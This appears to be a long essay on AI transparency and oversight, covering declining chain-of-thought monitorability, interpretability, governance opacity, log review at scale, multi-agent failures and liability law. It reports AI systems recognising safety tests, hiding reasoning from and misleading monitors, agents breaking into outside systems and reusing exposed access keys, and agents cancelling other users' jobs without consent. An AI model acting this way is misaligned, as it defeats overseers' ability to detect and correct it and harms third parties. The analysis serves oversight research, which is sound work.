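Unlike the bank's scoring model, a language model offers a view of its workings through its written chain of thought. A language model produces text in small pieces, and for each piece it passes its calculations through a fixed number of layers. When a problem needs a longer series of steps than the layers allow, the model has to write intermediate results in its chain of thought and read them back, much as people do long multiplication on paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a new opportunity for safety, because developers could read the text for signs that a model intended to misbehave. The paper also warns that the opportunity is fragile and that developers could lose it through their own design choices.

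Reading the reasoning does help. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference, reports that it works better in practical settings than watching actions alone, and that longer chains of thought usually reveal more. The most advanced models in that study were generally monitorable, though not perfectly. Monitorability, as UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it, is the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. (UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute.)

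*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

A model's written reasoning is more likely to include the important steps if the model needs to write them down. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the earlier models it tested could manage problems that would take about six minutes. Both figures are estimates, and the ability to do mathematics without writing doesn't show that a model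 could plan a theft that way. A model that can reason without writing may also still write out its reasoning. But the increase weakens the main reason for expecting the important steps to appear in the text.

The cause seems to be ordinary progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more unwritten reasoning when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, which is the main aim of that training. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence of the link and notes reports that Astra is a "looped" model. Such a model runs its calculations through the same layers several times before it writes the next piece of text, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down.

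A model might also control what it writes in its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI found models surprisingly bad at following instructions about the content of their reasoning, and took this as good news, since a model that can't steer its reasoning would struggle to disguise it. Larger models had more control, but control fell quickly with more training after the initial phase. In November, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning, which is part of this later training, can increase control, as can training on text that other models wrote. Later training can therefore lower or raise control, probably depending on what it rewards.

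UK AISI's December tests also showed that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The models were explicitly told to leave the content out, and the tests do not show how often models do this in ordinary use. In simulations, recent models also succeeded more often than earlier ones at evading a monitor that saw only their actions.

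OpenAI calls unwritten reasoning and control over written reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability, but its direct tests also suggest that Astra is harder to monitor than earlier models. The system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI did report this one, but reporting it does not restore the lost information. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, writes that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. That would make the safety gains harder to confirm, because part of the evidence for them comes from monitoring.

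A model's written reasoning can mislead even when the model needs it to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested the view that necessary reasoning must be informative. In experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families, monitoring failed at three different levels of necessity. Similarly, a baker's accountant might need a spreadsheet to work out a loan application, yet the bank might be unable to tell from it that the sales figures were false.

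Training can make a model's reasoning harder or easier to monitor. If a developer penalises a model for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts and behave as before. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that instead rewards a chain of thought for keeping as much information as possible about the model's eventual output. The method substantially restored monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor, and it improved predictions of safety-related behaviour in models they had not altered in this way. The decline in monitorability is therefore not inevitable, though nobody has yet shown that the method works on a leading model that can do 40 minutes' work without writing out its reasoning.

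Chain of thought is now better evidence that an agent is misbehaving than that it is not. If an agent writes that it is about to use a stranger's password, a monitor has good reason to stop it. But innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was a year ago. A bank that rents a model may also see only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, so it may miss a warning that the developer can see.

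### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to understand a model from its internal calculations instead of its words. A common tool is the probe, a small program that learns to recognise a particular property in the numbers that pass between a model's layers. A probe might reveal that the bank's model can work out an applicant's ethnicity from her postcode and spending. To find out whether this affects the model's loan decisions, researchers have to change the relevant numbers and see whether the decisions change.

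Such work can expose a gap between what a model does and how it explains itself. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. They reported that their tracing method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

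Internal evidence may become more important as models write out less of their reasoning. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared models that write out their reasoning with models that keep it as internal numbers. They tested whether a monitor could tell when a model had relied on a hint to answer a question. Success depended more on the task and on how much of the model's internals the monitor could use than on whether the model had written out its reasoning. This is encouraging for developers, who can see everything inside their own models. But reliance on a hint is simple to look for because the researchers planted the hint, whereas a developer searching for an unknown fault must first decide what to look for.

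UK AISI thinks the methods cannot yet replace readable reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* criticises OpenAI for having no promising backup plan and for not using other methods that look inside the model, although the company is investing in them.

In 2026, researchers can use interpretability to show that a model holds certain information, and sometimes that the information changes its answers, but they cannot rule out dangerous tendencies in a large model that they did not look for. Even a complete account of how the bank's model works would not settle whether the bank should use it. The bank would still have to decide whether postcodes are a fair basis for lending, who hears the baker's appeal and what happens when the model is wrong. Some uses do not require an understanding of the model's internals. For example, if a model writes a program that sorts a list, the user can check the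 sorted list.

### Are people any more transparent?

John Zerilli and three colleagues objected to much of this in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They argued that human decisions are opaque too, and that people who demand a full account of an algorithm's workings may be applying a double standard. A loan officer who turns the baker down might say that her cash flow looked thin, but he cannot describe what happened in his brain and may not know that her accent influenced him. Banks and courts accept explanations like his, which refer to what a person believed and wanted, so Zerilli and his colleagues see no good reason to require more of machines.

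The bank can question the software much more thoroughly than it can question the officer, which weakens the common reply that an officer can be questioned. The bank can submit the baker's application to the software 10,000 times with a different name, age or postcode, but an officer would notice if anyone tried this on him. The software's explanation of itself may be false, as Claude's account of its arithmetic was, but the officer's explanation of himself may also be false.

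A bigger difference between an officer and a model is that the officer can be punished. An officer who lies about his reasons can lose his job, and his colleagues learn from what happens to him. Withdrawing a model may prevent further mistakes, but it punishes nobody, so any sanction has to fall on the people who built or used it. Those people can be hard to identify without evidence of what the model did and why. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability for this reason among others, and that scrutiny should not be sacrificed for gains in capability.

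The number of decisions also matters. An officer who dislikes a certain accent might decide 1,000 applications a year, while a model with a similar bias might decide a million. Examining the model therefore justifies far more spending than examining any one officer, even if the two are equally opaque.

People also have long experience of one another, so a manager can guess that an officer will be careless on a Friday afternoon or lenient with an old friend, and can arrange the work accordingly. A model that handles difficult applications well may fail on an easy one for a reason that would never occur to a person, so a good record on familiar cases is less reassuring for a model than for an officer.

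Zerilli and colleagues' objection is strong against requiring software to explain every decision in more detail than a person could, but much weaker against requiring testing, records and someone accountable for the result. Banks already impose such controls on employees, whose reasoning is also opaque. An employee who can move large sums usually needs a second signature, however good their reasons sound. Applying the same standard to an AI agent with the same powers would mean more governance than many agents now have.

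### When the system adapts to oversight

Rost agrees that secrecy yields to disclosure, but argues that disclosure stops working once the system under oversight adapts to it. He extends Burrell's list to six forms of what he calls governance opacity:

- proprietary, where a company withholds information that an overseer could understand, as with COMPAS;
- complexity, where there is more material than an institution can review;
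- regulatory, where standards bodies turn words such as "fairness" into technical specifications without the democratic authority of the original law;
- epistemic, where no method of verification exists, because an inspector can count centrifuges at a nuclear plant but cannot count an AI model's abilities;
- adversarial, where the system recognises oversight and behaves differently under it;
- self-referential, where the organisation under oversight also designs, runs and interprets the oversight.

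Rost argues that disclosure cannot overcome adversarial or self-referential opacity. On adversarial opacity, he cites evidence that leading models detect safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their output, so even an evaluator with the full model and its training records may not know how it will behave in use. Self-referential opacity arises in arrangements such as AI companies' voluntary commitments, where nobody outside the company has the authority to act on what it discloses.

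The claim about adversarial opacity conflates disclosure with testing, which a regulator would want to separate. Reading a model's weights does not change the model, though it may behave differently when it recognises a test. That is a problem with recognisable tests more than with disclosure, and access to the model's internals might even help an evaluator find signs that it had recognised the test. Training that penalises written reasoning fits Rost's description better, since a model may respond by disclosing less. But the developer's training causes that adaptation, and the developer can avoid it by not penalising the reasoning.

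Adaptation also cannot explain every failure of disclosure that Rost lists. He accepts that no amount of disclosure would make an AI model's abilities countable, but nothing in that case adapts to anyone.

Rost rated six real arrangements on six criteria, such as accountability and the power to correct or stop a system. Of the five that govern AI, the US Food and Drug Administration's rules for medical devices got one weak rating, sentencing tools and the EU's AI Act got three each, the UK AI Security Institute got four, and the companies' voluntary commitments got six. Arrangements for more capable systems generally got more weak ratings, though not in a strict order, and Rost made all the ratings himself. He also acknowledges that the arrangements for the most capable models are the newest and weakest institutions. Medical devices have had a regulator with legal powers for decades, while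 the companies' commitments are weak because the companies made them voluntary. Six cases cannot separate the effect of more capable systems from that of weaker institutions, and Rost offers the pattern as a hypothesis.

Rost also says what would count against his claim: a highly capable system that disclosure could make transparent, or a simple one that adapts to oversight. Both have plausible examples. OpenAI's agents were highly capable, but much of what Hugging Face needed to know was already in OpenAI's alerts and records, and an early warning from OpenAI might have prevented the break-in. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran fairly simple software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Rost could reply that Volkswagen's engineers, not the software, adapted to oversight, and that a model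 which learns to recognise tests without anyone intending it is harder to catch. Even so, the Volkswagen case suggests that observing a system in normal use can reveal what an announced test misses.

The most defensible version of his thesis is the narrower claim that disclosure is unreliable when a system behaves differently under observation, and achieves little when nobody outside the company can act on it. Governments can remedy the second problem by creating an outside body with legal powers, however capable the models become. The first requires evidence from real use, better access to models' internals and training that keeps their written reasoning informative, and nobody yet knows how much these will help.

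Some forms of control need much less understanding. Rost points out that a regulator can order a system to shut down without knowing how it works, which may be why the power to correct systems depended more on the quality of the institution than on the technology. But someone still has to know that something is wrong before giving the order. The bank can switch off its overdraft agent without knowing why the agent cut the baker's limit, but it first has to find out about the cut.

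## Opacity across many systems

Even if the bank fully understood its overdraft agent and could explain every cut to a customer's limit, it would not know that agents at five other banks had cut the limits of other bakeries in the same town that night. Nor would it know that the flour mill supplying them all was about to run out of cash. Each bank might be able to justify its own decisions, but nobody would know the combined effect of the six agents' decisions.

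Better tools for looking inside a model do little about this. Four kinds of knowledge are missing, and each needs a different remedy:

- what the records contain, because six banks log millions of decisions a night and nobody can read them all;
- who is responsible, because the mill's website gets thousands of enquiries from agents and the mill cannot tell who runs them;
- how the agents behave as a group, because the trouble starts only when several of them react to the same news;
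- what the developer knows, for instance that its model overreacts to late payments.

### Too many records

Records are hard to search even when one company holds them all, as Anthropic found when it looked for cases in which its models had attacked real systems. It first scanned about 141,000 test runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan relied on a search by an AI agent, which missed a batch of runs that also had internet access, and nothing in the results would have revealed the omission. Anthropic found the batch, which contained a fourth incident, in August because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside organisation.

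Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from hacking tests, other evaluations, training and the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts). It first filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, that had such signs. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

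People could not have done this by reading. Reading the 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would take about 767,000 hours, or roughly 380 working years of 2,000 hours. The full 481 million would take about 20,000 working years. Five minutes is an optimistic estimate, because the runs in the four incidents each lasted between 10 and 34 hours, and two of them involved around 2,000 actions.

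Auditors usually check large volumes of records by random sampling, which works for common faults but is nearly useless for rare, serious ones. If a fraction *p* of records contains a certain event, the chance that *n* random records all lack it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*, so a 95% chance of catching a one-in-10,000 mistake requires about 30,000 tests. The four incidents consisted of seven runs. If such runs keep occurring at a rate of seven in 481 million, a reviewer would need to read about 206 million transcripts to have the same chance of seeing one, which would take about 8,600 working years.

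An automated screen can check every record, but it raises false alarms. One that wrongly flags 1% of 481 million records flags 4.8 million, or nearly 700,000 for each of the seven real runs. A second stage reduces these to a manageable number. If Claude wrongly flagged 1% of the 9.2 million transcripts it reviewed, people would have to read 92,000. That would take 46 people a month, which a large AI company can afford but the shop cannot.

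Each stage can also discard real incidents. If each keeps 90%, together they lose 19%. The second search found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it worked, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four also resembled one another, because all came from hacking tests built by the same partner. Because the first stage looked for internet access, it would probably have missed an agent that deceived a user or damaged files inside a closed system. The search is good evidence that attacks like these on outside systems were rare, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of harm.

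### AI reviewing AI

At this scale, AI has to do most of the transcript review, and whatever misled the agent may also mislead the AI reviewer. Anthropic tested this with a monitor, built on another Claude model, that reads transcripts after the event. While Claude Mythos 5 was publishing its malicious package, its written reasoning kept describing the internet as simulated. This misled the monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

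Hiding the reasoning from the monitor can make it miss attacks. The monitor also caught the attack by Anthropic's internal research model, but probably only because that model's reasoning described the harm it was causing. When the monitor had only the instructions, commands and results, it flagged nothing. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and act on either alarm, but this would produce more false alarms.

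Another of Anthropic's experiments suggests that a reviewer can sometimes avoid an agent's mistake even when both are the same model. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original run's commands one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the attack, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence at only about 1% of its actions. The mistake in this case came less from the model than from the hours of reasoning accumulated in its record, and a reviewer that does not read that reasoning can avoid being influenced by it. Fresh copies would still make any mistakes common to every copy, however, and Kim and colleagues' work on correlated errors suggests that models from different companies share many of these mistakes too.

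Shared blind spots also make it hard to estimate how much a review has missed. Suppose that 100 runs contain serious misbehaviour and two reviewers each find 90 of them. If their mistakes are independent, about 81 runs will appear on both lists. An auditor who knows only these figures can estimate the total as 90 × 90 / 81 = 100. The two lists together contain 99 runs, so about one is missing. But if the reviewers share a blind spot, both may find the same 90 runs. The estimate is then 90 × 90 / 90 = 90, and the auditor concludes that nothing is missing, even though both reviewers missed the same ten runs. Close agreement between two AI reviewers is reassuring only if there is separate evidence that they make different mistakes.

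A company can get some of this evidence by hiding known cases of misbehaviour among the transcripts and counting how many the reviewer finds. Anthropic considers it crucial to test monitors against the kind of biased reasoning that misled this one. Such tests work only for failures that somebody has thought of. People can also check part of the AI's work. Anthropic's researchers did this for the programs that graded transcripts in its investigation, but there was too much output to check it all. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions, such as the jump from 1% to 50%, more than any single rate.

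### Actions nobody can trace

Anthropic had its agents' records, but people investigating agents on the open web often have only what the agents left behind. After the news that OpenAI's agents had been trading tips on a German wiki, volunteers began looking for other sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to a group called Swarmchasers, which says it has linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including the wiki of a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds are a handful of posts, and much of the material has not been independently confirmed. For most of the new sites, the volunteers could not tell who was running the agents.

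Some of the traces were detailed. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to the chemistry wiki between May and July and exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a task involving cancer statistics in Iowa. Agents also collected access keys that people had left exposed and used them to download public crime figures from an FBI site. One researcher found signs of this on a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. Agents had requested a single campus news page tens of thousands of times. The requests contained their crime-data queries and one person's access key, all of which the university's log displayed publicly.

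The researchers believe that OpenAI built these agents, but OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki when Axios reported on the search. Repeated phrases are no better proof that OpenAI built the agents than the account names on the wiki were. Searching for those phrases also finds only agents that resemble the ones already found, so it would probably have missed an agent that used an ordinary name or read pages without posting. The count of 14 sites could therefore be too high or too low. Vanderbilt was a lucky find, because most websites keep their visitor logs private.

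Tracing is much easier for the operator. A developer can search its own transcripts for a website's address, much as the first stage of Anthropic's large search looked for web addresses in general. The chemistry teacher has to work backwards from a few strange edits and may not know which company to ask. Even recognising a visitor as an agent can be difficult. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, found that most do not by default disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. Identifiers would help, but only for agents whose operators used them.

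### What tests of one agent miss

Someone who studied agents one at a time could misjudge what they would do together, even if every agent were identified and every log were open. Suppose nine agents each have a job to send to one of two services. Service A can finish six jobs and service B can finish two. Each agent chooses A seven times in nine. If seven agents choose A and two choose B, the services finish eight jobs, the maximum. But if all nine agents base their choice on the same signal, they all choose the same service, and only six jobs get done if it is A, or two if it is B. In both cases, an inspector who watched any one agent would see it choose A seven times in nine.

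*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment with nine agents and eight jobs that they could complete. The paper reports that with two of the models, groups had markedly different results even though their members chose each service at nearly the same rate. The groups differed only in whether their agents received the same random number or different ones.

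A shared forecast can have a similar effect. In the driving experiment in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), AI agents that got the same message about other drivers tended to react in the same way. More than half of the 240 human participants had average travel times under 60 minutes, but none of the agents did. The paper recommends testing populations of agents, because choices that are plausible for each individual may not produce a good result for the group.

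Agents that share a goal can also do worse together than alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to build a program that would decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget was enough to treat only 14. The experiment measured which goal the agents would give up.

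The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided up the work, and the programmers could not message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did, missing 16 or 17 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about one point and five points for the two less capable models.

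In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to attract views while avoiding misinformation. The results showed no pattern of more capable models making worse teams. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17. Neither a test of a single agent nor a test of the team on a different task would have predicted how the team behaved.

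Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label what the agents did in each run. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it would miss sick patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they found it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less of the gap on the recommender task.

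This kind of failure is hard to find in the records. A programmer agent's transcript might show that it received an assignment, completed it correctly and stopped. The failure occurred because nobody ran the whole program, and no transcript has an entry for the missing test.

Neither having the agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. A company could do both without understanding the model any better.

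The gap may not be the same size in other kinds of work. Srinivasan and colleagues chose both programming tasks because earlier research had found a gap there, deliberately made the goals conflict, and used only Claude models. When they had agents write consulting proposals, the gap was clear for the oldest model but smaller for most of the newer ones.

### When each agent has a different user

The programmers in that study worked for the same project, but agents that share a calendar or budget often work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in four such settings and tested up to five models in each. Teams in which each user had a separate agent did worse in every setting than a single coordinator that served all the users.

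In one setting, four to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for teams whose agents could send messages and 7% for teams whose agents could not. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that took any action fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5.

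Agents running on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually had better overall results than other runs of the same scenario. Someone who looked only at the overall results would have approved of these runs without learning that agents had interfered with other users' jobs.

In another setting, groups of users had agents place a shared food order or book a trip, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. By the time an agent placed the order, the request had been sent to it in 94% to 99% of cases, but the agent had the message in view in only 47% to 67%. Someone reading a log of sent messages could easily conclude that agents had ignored the user, when many had placed the order before the message reached them.

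Which remedy worked depended on the setting. Adding a team leader helped when agents shared a computing budget. In group orders, letting only a leader check out was about as effective as rerunning a failed attempt. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with about 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged. For agents booking urgent appointments at a full clinic, better instructions raised the teams' success rate above the coordinator's.

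Paliskara and colleagues designed the scenarios to create competition. They used Claude to judge whether an agent had consented, and did not check those judgements against people's. They scored the outcomes mechanically, so the main comparisons do not depend on Claude's judgement. Separate agents can work well with the right rules, but the researchers found those rules by reading every agent's record and changing the system for all the agents. Nobody can do that for agents that meet on the open web.

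### Messages that people cannot read

Agents that work together for a long time might also develop their own conventions. Suppose the refund agent and the courier agent start using "blue 4" to mean a customer who complains often, and the courier agent starts giving those customers later deliveries. The shop could keep every message and still not know why some people's parcels were always late. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists communication that drifts beyond what people can read among the failures that could weaken oversight. It also lists steganography, which is hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text.

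This is still mainly a future risk. The volunteers could read the agents' wiki posts, and the messages that Wijk and colleagues quoted from OpenAI's improvised board were in plain English. A developer who rewarded agents for keeping messages short might cause such drift by accident. The shop could require its agents to use plain language and occasionally test whether a person who reads the messages can predict what the agents do next. That is harder when the other agent belongs to someone else.

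### Facts that only the developer holds

Other facts are available only to the company that has them. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents, as of 31 December 2025. They found no public information for 17% of all entries (227 of 1,350) and 56% of the 240 entries on safety. Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than of the underlying model. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four companies sent substantive comments.

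A developer that publishes no test results may still have tested its agent. Staufer and colleagues used public sources and did not test the agents themselves, so their index cannot be used to distinguish a developer that tests thoroughly in private from one that does not test at all. A shop choosing between two agents cannot tell the difference either. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found little public information about safety. Developers reported an outside safety evaluation for fewer than 10% of its 67 systems. The editions used different rules for choosing agents, so comparing them would not show whether disclosure has improved.

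Nearly all the agents in the newer index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so many agents may share the same faults. Firms that deploy agents rely on what a few developers choose to tell them about those faults.

Outside reviewers can narrow this gap if developers give them access to internal material. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of that argument for METR using the internal version, which includes material left out of the public one. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they considered the evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment with confidence. Examples missing from the public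 version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Readers still have to take this arrangement into account, because they would never see a review that a company had vetoed.

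METR had better terms for a review of another part of the report in November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the private report and extensive other data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted information. This right is modest but useful, because it lets readers know that information is missing. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

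A few reviews do not give an overall picture of the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came closer, with a pilot assessment of the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, but it covered one month and needed all four companies to take part. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that it is premature to talk about outside verification while companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could prove or disprove. Her caution is more persuasive because METR would probably get more work from a system of outside verification.

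### Do fuller logs solve the problem?

Someone with an agent's full log can usually find out what that one agent did much more easily than a detective can find out what a person did. The log can include every command, result and message, along with the reasoning the agent wrote down, while a loan officer's phone call may leave no record. The developer can also rerun the agent with altered evidence, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

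Incidents are harder to investigate when different organisations keep different parts of the record. Reid and colleagues distinguish three situations. In the simplest, one organisation governs all the agents and can collect every log. In the second, several organisations share a system under agreed rules, and an investigator depends on what those rules require them to share. In the third, the open internet, there is no central authority, and an investigator may not even know which logs exist. In the July attack, Hugging Face and OpenAI each held only part of the record.

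Giving everyone access to the logs would expose private information. The refund agent's log records that a customer's mother is in hospital, and Vanderbilt's public page revealed a stranger's access key. There are good reasons to let only a few people read such records, but so far the companies that keep them have mostly decided who those people are. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information. The agreement, which runs for eight weeks at first, does not give the same access to the organisations that Claude broke into.

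Logs are also incomplete. They contain only the reasoning that a model writes down, and they rarely show how its actions affected anyone else. Anthropic suggests that when its monitor could not read the research model's reasoning, it may have missed the model's attack because the transcript alone gave little sign that anyone had been harmed. Some agents run with nobody monitoring their logs. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report by the blogger thezvi, lists unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources among Anthropic's disclosures about itself. If a leading developer can overlook its own agents, a small deployer probably can too.

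Full records are uncommon even in science, where researchers expect to check one another's work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out scientific research. The developers of 83% had released the code, but only 38% had released the execution traces or the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's chance choices) that others would need to reproduce a run. Most businesses that use agents are under no such pressure to let others check their work.

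The fuller logs make it possible in principle to answer many questions about agents, but someone has to combine the right logs. The bank's log would show that its agent cut the baker's limit at two in the morning. The mill's accounts would show missed payments from the baker and five other bakeries later that day. To explain the mill's trouble, someone would need permission to read both records and a reason to compare them.

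## Incentives, liability and law

If a court could order the banks to pay for the mill's losses, someone would have a reason to compare the banks' records with the mill's. The prospect of such an order might also make the banks more careful. Premise 6 is that private incentives and existing law still do not produce enough care. That is open to dispute, because firms already lose money when their agents fail and courts already have plenty of law to apply.

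### Why firms might already be careful enough

The shop pays for wrong refunds and loses customers when its agent handles complaints badly. Courts may also hold it to promises made through its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger they could claim a bereavement discount after the trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages, without needing a special law on AI.

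Other existing laws cover much of what agents do. Negligence law lets people claim compensation for harm caused by a stranger's carelessness. Consumer law forbids businesses from misleading customers. Data-protection law restricts what a shop may tell a courier about a customer's stay in hospital.

Online commerce already has safeguards against mistaken purchases. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 including fees. They note that sellers ask for a card or bank account, and that banks decline payments a customer can't afford and can often reverse a mistaken purchase through a chargeback. They conclude that current practices appear robust against such errors. Their conclusion is persuasive for purchases, although a chargeback may move the loss to a seller who did nothing wrong. These safeguards do not help when an agent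 mistakenly sends a message rather than a payment.

Computer-misuse law fits agents less well. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence only if they intend to gain access to a computer and know that the access is unauthorised. No published account suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face could sue for negligence without proving intent, but it would have to show that OpenAI had failed to take reasonable care. Kolt cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that using an AI agent instead of a human one should not lower anyone's duty of care. If courts accept that view, existing law could cover much of what agents do.

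### When other people bear the cost

An externality is a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose the shop's agents would cause £100,000 of harm a year if nobody checked their work. The shop would bear 30% of this in mistaken refunds and lost customers, and the rest would fall on outsiders such as the customer's mother. The shop can buy a basic check or a thorough one.

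| Checking | Cost of checking | Remaining harm | Shop's 30% share | Total cost to the shop | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £0 | £100,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 | £100,000 |
| Basic | £10,000 | £40,000 | £12,000 | £22,000 | £50,000 |
| Thorough | £25,000 | £10,000 | £3,000 | £28,000 | £35,000 |

The basic check is cheapest for the shop, even though the thorough check would be cheapest for everyone together. The thorough check costs £15,000 more than the basic one and prevents £30,000 more harm, of which the shop would have borne only £9,000.

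In this example, the shop still prevents 60% of the harm out of self-interest, and even an imperfect law could lead it to prevent the rest. The shop would choose the thorough check if it bore more than half of all the harm. It bears 30% anyway, so courts would only have to make it pay for about 29% of what outsiders lose. Whether premise 6 is true therefore depends heavily on how often outsiders recover their losses. To recover them, outsiders must find out that an agent was involved, identify who ran it and be able to afford a claim.

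Liability also deters a firm only up to the value of its assets. If a company with £200,000 runs an agent that could cause £5 million of harm, it can lose at most £200,000, so the other £4.8 million gives it no reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers charged careless firms more, but they would have to know which firms were careless.

### Four problems with delegating to an agent

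Kolt starts from the relationship between an agent and its principal, the person or firm that delegates the work. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when the agent departs from what the principal wants and the principal cannot easily check. Agency law has rules for the same situation. American courts do not generally treat software as a legal agent, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt therefore uses agency law to identify problems, without assuming that its rules already bind AI.

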